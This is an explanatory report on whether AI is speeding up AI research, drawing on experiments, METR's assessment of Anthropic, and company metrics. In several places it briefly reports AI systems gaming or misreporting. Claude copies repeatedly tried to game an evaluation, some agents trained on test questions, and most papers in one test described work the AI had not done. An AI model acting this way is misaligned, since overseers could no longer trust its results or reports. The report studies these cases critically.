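Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can produce its own training data in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that this seems to work fairly well, but that AI will probably need new methods to learn from as few examples as people do.

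AI research is easier to check than most work, so a lack of data might not stop AI from getting better at improving AI. It might not improve as quickly at other tasks, though. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which software efficiency rises faster and faster but AI's usefulness in the wider economy does not. A forecaster who expects self-improvement to lead soon to superintelligence has to assume that the gains spread beyond AI research.

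### The length of training runs

Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go around the loop once. He shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. Training runs can take three months or more, and at a fixed three months per model, a company gets four rounds a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger improvement than the last, but it would be much less sudden than the standard equations imply.

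In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes less than three months from about the eighth month, and about two weeks by the end. At that pace, companies would have to use most improvements without training a new model from scratch. They can already do this with some improvements, such as running the same model more cheaply or refining it after its main training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far these methods can go.

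### Why Naam thinks the loop is too weak

In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to automate its own research eventually, but doubts this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

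Cunningham and colleagues also find the current loop too weak, but by much less. They estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that tripling efficiency has required roughly tripling research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%, or 60% of what is needed, and they think it has been rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of the researchers call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better software.

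Naam disagrees with Chan and colleagues partly because they measure different things. Naam's estimate is based on today's AI, which still needs people, while r applies after full automation. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now and strong enough later. Chan and colleagues themselves say AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the necessary level.

They also disagree about how much of AI's activity turns into progress. Naam notes that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as in 2025, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. This is a good reason not to treat AI activity as progress, but it doesn't show how useful the experiments were, or whether a shortage of chips limited how many they ran. Naam also wrote before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If AI caused most of that increase,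 the loop is probably stronger than his data suggested.

The estimates differ most on the value of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that ten times as many researchers would make software improve 25 times as fast. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that when many agents work on the same hard problem, each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed gain or less. Returns that weak couldn't sustain the loop if each doubling of efficiency needed a fixed percentage more research than the last. But Naam accepts that agents working on independent problems can produce results in proportion to their number. His evidence therefore matters most if AI research depends on a few very hard problems, and much less if it consists of thousands of small improvements that agents can pursue separately.

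Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but r can still be above 1 if extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty.

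### Experiments to measure the compute limit

Company records can't easily show what researchers would achieve without more chips, because staff and computing power have grown together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could run the largest of these tests, which would require enough computing power to train a leading model.

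Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both inputs by giving teams random amounts of research labor and computing power. Using AI agents as the extra labor would cost less than hiring people. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.

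However, answers about small changes may do little to resolve the question. The table shows how much total research effort would grow if a company added researchers but no computing power, assuming computing power starts at two-thirds of research spending.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 2x the researchers | Effort with 100x the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first model) | 1.3x | 20x |
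| 1 (Ho and Whitfill's middle case) | 1.3x | 4.6x |
| 0.5 | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second model) | 1x | 1x |

A manager imagining twice as many researchers could hardly tell the first three cases apart, but the cases differ enormously at a hundred times as many. The most useful trial would therefore hold a team's computing power fixed, increase its AI labor tenfold and then a hundredfold, and test the resulting methods in a large training run. If the improvements kept growing, the compute objection would be much weaker. If they leveled off after the first increase, millions of AI researchers would add little until companies built more data centers.

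## Experiments that give AI systems real research problems

Models of the feedback loop start from AI that can already do research. Several groups have tested how close today's systems are to this by giving them problems that human researchers have worked on. The tests differ mainly in how much they leave the AI to decide. In some, a program scores every attempt and the AI only has to raise the score, while in others the AI also has to work out what would count as an answer.

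### Inventing a training method

The most direct test of invention would be to have a model develop a training method as good as one that people have developed but not yet published. If the model already knows about the human method, the test no longer measures invention, because the model can recall the method and only has to get it working. Even a vague memory helps, because it narrows down which of many possible directions to try. Cutting off the internet during the test doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and researchers can't tell from a good result whether the model remembered the idea or thought of it independently.

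A single low score wouldn't show whether the trend view or the insight view is right, because both are consistent with a low score today. Researchers would have to test several generations of models to see whether scores rise. Later models' training data will include the original method, so each generation would need new, unpublished ones. Each test would also need more than one method, because some are harder to invent than others.

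Prime Intellect, an AI company, tried to get more original work from agents by denying them internet access on a training task. In earlier experiments, the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on changes other people had already submitted. This time the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

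People have produced such methods on similar problems. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives the example of Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights that cut training time in the NanoGPT training contest by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The paper also describes an AI system that improved a piece of chip-level code by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who had set that task said the AI's strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. The history of training data suggests that improvements like this can add up to a lot of progress, so even if AI hasn't produced a method like Muon, that doesn't mean it contributes little.

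### Questions from unpublished papers

Another way to keep the answer from a model is to use unpublished research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives have changed from the data it was built for. The team gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing power and full use of the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

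The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly when difficulties arose. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist. The reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

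Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and their main reviewer rejected every draft. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but failed to act on the most important criticisms. Neither started over, even though each had more than half of its model budget left. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good paper, because it never received one.

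Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on other questions. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. There was also no direct comparison with humans, because the original authors had spent months on the questions and no human researcher tried them under the same six-day limit.

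The repeated mistakes are better evidence than the number of rejections. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same problems in two pilot runs, and saw most of them again when they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own agent software. Sol also managed its budget badly, but differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. These runs suggest that the failures weren't limited to one model or one set of tools, though all the runs concerned the same two questions.

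The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Both could matter in a close case, but these grades were far from borderline. The team also couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

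A larger test at Carnegie Mellon University included newer models, though its problems came from other sciences. Inc. Russia reports that specialists from US Department of Energy laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and nine AI systems wrote a paper on each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a scientific integrity check, usually because they described work the AI hadn't done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check, but it also judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

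### AI-written papers that passed review

AI systems have done better with conference reviewers. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote three papers, which Sakana submitted to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance. Chan and colleagues describe this as an early proof of concept. The company Intology reported a more impressive result. Its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a conference on language research, though people helped to prepare the paper and reply to its reviewers.

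Peer review at AI conferences is a noisy test. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, someone who submits three has about an even chance of having at least one accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, although Sakana reported its two failures.

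The workshop result therefore shows that AI could produce a paper good enough for some reviewers, but not how often it could do so. It is also consistent with the later rejections, because a workshop accepts less ambitious work than the main conference and its reviewers hadn't spent months on the same question.

### A safety problem where AI beat researchers

In an Anthropic experiment, AI did far better than people at working out how a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. The problem matters because people may have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In the test, the weak model taught the stronger one to judge which of two chat responses was better. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers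 reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing a forum, reached 0.97 in five more days at a cost of about $18,000.

The methods didn't all transfer well. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was half a point, which was not statistically significant. The copies of Claude tended to exploit quirks of the small models they were working with, and repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusually suitable for automation because it had one objective measure of success.

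This is strong evidence that AI can search for solutions faster than people when a program scores the attempts. It also supports the worry about computing power for experiments, because the best method found on small models did not measurably improve a much larger one.

### Measuring research taste

Some tests of research taste ask models to judge or propose ideas without running any experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing.

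*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so a model with better taste than the researchers could get a low score.

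Chan and colleagues cite *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that AI can sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. A model that could do this reliably would need to run fewer experiments, so a shortage of computing power would be less of an obstacle.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, is the most thorough test, and it separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next. The eight problems are new and unpublished, and include choosing training data and refining existing models. Each attempt can last up to five days and use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for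 AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts worked with the same AI coder and the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard. Taste is then

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it.

If the expert takes 20 hours and the model takes 10, the multiplier is 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15x to 4.37x, on the seven problems it didn't refuse. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

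The multiplier of the best models doubled every 3.0 months from December 2025 on, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The trends probably differ because scores rise quickly at first and slowly later, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's score much sooner without finishing far ahead. The faster trend is the better one for estimating how much computing power AI taste could save, and the slower one for estimating how much better the discoveries are getting.

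Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found no inventions in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs either. The human experts didn't invent anything new in this sense. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. The problems evidently didn't require inventions, or didn't allow enough time for them. The models' lack of inventions therefore doesn't support the insight view, because it can't show that people have an ability that models lack.

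A smaller experiment within TasteVal comes closer to separating the two views. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. The newer model's multiplier was 8 times as high as the older one's with the scoring method visible and more than 9 times as high with it hidden. If AI were improving only on tasks with a known scoring method, the second ratio should have been much smaller. However, the drops weren't statistically significant, and the models could try to guess the hidden scoring method, while in real research there may be none to guess.

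The models also had weaknesses that a good supervisor would notice. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Models are improving more slowly at predicting results. Across 1,173 experiments, the best model had closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and Jaffe and Sherburn's trend doesn't reach 90% until October 2030.

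When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions from August, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models are improving equally fast at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test. Evidence from political science makes that assumption doubtful. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

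Jaffe and Sherburn also added their measure of taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model of the feedback loop. If AI runs all the research and no money goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself under only about half of those assumptions, and never when experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Better taste may therefore do little to start an explosion until AI can replace nearly all human researchers.

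### METR's trials of coding tools

An older experiment shows why researchers' impressions are a poor substitute for tests. In 2025, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer tools made developers faster. But METR could no longer measure the effect reliably, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. If AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial that includes only the other tasks will find no speedup.

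Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three one-hour tasks in parallel finishes all three in an hour, but a study that times each task separately would record no improvement. METR is looking for other methods, such as automatically analyzing transcripts of agents' work.

The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed may hold up longer than the slowdown itself, because it concerns people's judgment rather than a particular model's ability. It is a reason to be cautious about staff surveys of uplift, but we can't infer from it how large the error is now, or even whether people still overestimate the benefit.

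### How soon the results go out of date

Scores on problems with a clear target go out of date fastest. In PostTrainBench, agents refine small language models after their main training. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, while Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 23.2% by March 2026. The unrefined models averaged 7.5%, and versions refined by human teams at the models' own companies scored 51.1%. In about six months, the agents' improvement over the unrefined models rose from roughly 6% of the human teams' improvement to 36%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and newer models have appeared since, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They also don't help decide between the two views, because both predict improvement on tasks like this.

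TasteVal's 2.3x figure will probably be out of date within months too, but P-Zero Research has kept its problems secret and can give them to new models. The results from the version with hidden scoring will be the most informative. If the trend view is right, models should keep improving on that version about as fast as on the ordinary one. If they level off there while continuing to improve elsewhere, that will be good evidence for the insight view.

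The unpublished-paper test is already partly out of date. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, scored 0.84x in TasteVal, so Opus 5.5 is about 2.7 times as good at choosing experiments by that measure. It is unclear whether this would have saved the papers, since the agents failed with money and time left. The personas paper has since been published, so later models may know its findings. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. If grades rise steadily over the next few generations, it will be hard to argue that AI needs a new idea to do open-ended research. If newer models do the engineering ever faster but still get grades of 1 and 2, extending trends from scored tasks will look like a poor way to forecast when research will be automated.

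## Measurements from inside AI companies

Outsiders set the problems in the experiments where AI systems work on research. AI companies also have records of the research their systems do and of how quickly each new model improves on the last. Outsiders had seen little of this data until METR examined Anthropic's records in 2026.

### METR's access and its main measurement

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, headcounts, computing budgets, counts of code and internal surveys. Mowshowitz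 notes that the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld a few items altogether.

METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes estimate a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. One can look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores up to some date and another to later scores, then comparing the slopes.

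METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied how it did the analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz points out that someone outside the company who looked only at released models could see a single step up with Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

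Two separate criticisms lead to a lower figure of 1.4. One, from Toby Ord, is about the size of training runs. As Rodriguez explains, Mythos came from a much larger run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because one large run can make a line fitted to a single year of models too steep even if training compute grows at its usual rate over the longer term.

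METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of its recent speed is catching up. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

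If 1.4 is right, Anthropic made about 17 months of progress in the past year, which would still be an acceleration but a much smaller one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, partly because it ruled out other explanations, such as faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

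The timing also fits, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work. One said people had found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

The argument from timing is weaker than it looks because METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If something else helped start the acceleration, the improvement in Claude's coding that same month matters less. The argument by elimination is better, but its strength depends on how thoroughly METR could examine the alternatives, and Anthropic redacted most of that reasoning.

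Staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months, including shortages of data, computing power for training or experiments, and better algorithms. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. This is relevant to the objection that automated researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its final assessment. A year without a bottleneck is also not enough to infer the value of r after full automation, when a company might have a thousand times as much research labor per chip.

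Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the other key evidence, from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that describing exactly what drove the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a real danger if the methods work. A company would also say this to protect trade secrets, and McCandlish openly cited commercial sensitivity too.

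The missing evidence may be less decisive than readers imagine. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some of METR's team disagreed with one another. The headline conclusion is the view of most of the people who worked on the project.

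The public can therefore partly check one measurement but not the expert judgment. The judgment still deserves considerable weight, because METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Other skeptics had also expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much faster the researchers must be

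Doubling a company's progress requires much more than doubling the speed of its researchers, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Progress in effective compute comes from computing power and from better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. Software research in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labor, so

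labor uplift = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9.

Cotra raises this to about 10, because several months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas and researchers now need more uplift to keep up the same pace. She compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in one another's way.

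Cotra finds her estimate surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But the agreement depends a good deal on her assumptions. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the uplift is the cube of the speedup in software progress rather than the square. That gives 8 to 27, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If we start from Ord's 1.4 instead and assume that software normally provides half of all progress, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. With labor and computing power equally important, that would require an uplift of only about 3. The staff's figure comes from informal polls and is too weak to show which calculation is right.

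### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI "dramatically" accelerates the company's research. Its policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, as long as AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. Observing or expecting that pace is enough to meet the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". More importantly for forecasts, Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before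 automating it fully.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but it probably would have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR's own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key areas, and nobody had reported the model automating any of them. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it hadn't published.

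In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

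METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic first said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later version, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold and was still evaluating what this meant.

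The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far too small to measure when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could defend saying it was above or below the threshold. It also had commercial reasons to lean either way, because faster progress might attract investors, while crossing the threshold would oblige it to take expensive precautions. When a company claims to be just above or below a threshold like this, readers should ask for the full confidence interval.

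### Three companies' figures

Anthropic also reports that Claude did 26% of its research work in August with only high-level supervision from people, up from 1% in March. This share depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks. It could rise quickly if staff gave Claude many small analyses, even if they kept the most important decisions for themselves.

OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. These are real tasks, which makes them more informative than most benchmarks, but staff chose which ones to hand over. The rise understates the agents' improvement if staff handed over more ambitious tasks as the agents got better,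 and overstates it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's capability index had risen steadily, except that one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and investment.

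AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but only Anthropic appears to have sped up substantially, so the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the pace of progress. The companies may differ in how well their models do research or in what limits their work. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also come from its low starting point, as the comparison with other developers suggests.

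AI may still be contributing to progress at Google DeepMind despite the steady trend. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help. This could partly reconcile the October report with an interview, covered by The News International at the end of November, in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, a much looser use of the term than Anthropic's. The change in tone might also reflect newer models or the different audience. Without updated figures, his remark is weak evidence that Google DeepMind's progress has accelerated since October.

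### Why code counts, surveys and indexes disagree

Anthropic alone has produced figures that could support almost any opinion about how much AI has sped up research:

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of merged code | More than 80% in May 2026 | Who writes the code |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in spring 2026 | How much code there is |
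| Research done with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026 | How much work people hand over |
| Staff reports of productivity | About 12x in autumn 2026 | How much people think AI helps them |
| Growth of the AECI | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How fast the resulting models improve |

If AI wrote only what people would have written anyway, its share of the code could reach 80% without any increase in speed. The volume of code is more informative. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what the eightfold rise in volume implied for research. He assumed that each line was as useful and as concise as before, and that people divided their time sensibly between coding and other work. Under these assumptions, every model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents.

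A simplified model shows why the answer is so much smaller than eight. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, with coding making up a fraction s of the work. If the amount of code grows eightfold and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 8ˢ. It doubles if coding is a third of the work (8^(1/3) = 2) and grows 2.8-fold if coding is half. Kwa also argues that if more code did little for research, sensible researchers would have stopped producing so much of it and spent their time on something else.

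The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the code contributes to research. Anthropic sells coding tools and other software, so its engineers may have commercial reasons to write code that does nothing for research. AI may also write longer programs for the same job, and employees may produce more code because managers can easily see it. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. Separating research code from product code would test the argument better than refining the economic model.

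Surveys cover all of a person's work, including work that produces no code, but the answers depend on how people interpret the questions. In METR's (2026) survey of AI usage, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. Value can grow much less than speed. For example, someone who uses AI to write ten scripts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at writing scripts, but may have needed only two of them.

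METR's staff gave lower estimates of AI's help than any other group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate that help, including its own trial in which AI slowed developers down. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

Even a clear definition may not produce a reliable answer. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were true, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. Few employees have experience that would help them judge such a trade, and it gets harder as they forget what working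 without AI was like. The newer figure of 12x is about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. That rise is better evidence than the figure itself, provided staff don't exaggerate more than they did before.

A capability index avoids these problems by measuring the models that research produces. But it can't show whether better models came from AI assistance, more chips or more staff, and it mostly contains tasks with checkable answers. It can also miss improvements that matter to a research company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes an internal model that scored only 1.5 points higher on the AECI, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses Anthropic built the model for internal research and didn't give it the general skills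 that most benchmarks measure.

The index is the best of these measures for telling whether progress has sped up, while surveys and records of the work are more useful for finding out why. If all five measures rise at once, as they did at Anthropic, that is better evidence than a rise in any one. It is still weaker than five independent confirmations, because better coding alone would raise most of them.

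### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mainly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much research AI has automated. It proposes metrics that companies and outside organizations could track, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI subverts human control.

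The capital share is the portion of spending that goes to things like computing power rather than people. If AI is replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to running AI. OpenAI's median researcher already used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the feedback loop was much less likely to sustain itself if a third of research spending still went to people. But buying more chips to train larger models also raises the capital share, even if AI does none of the research, so companies would need to report the cost of AI research agents separately from the cost of training.

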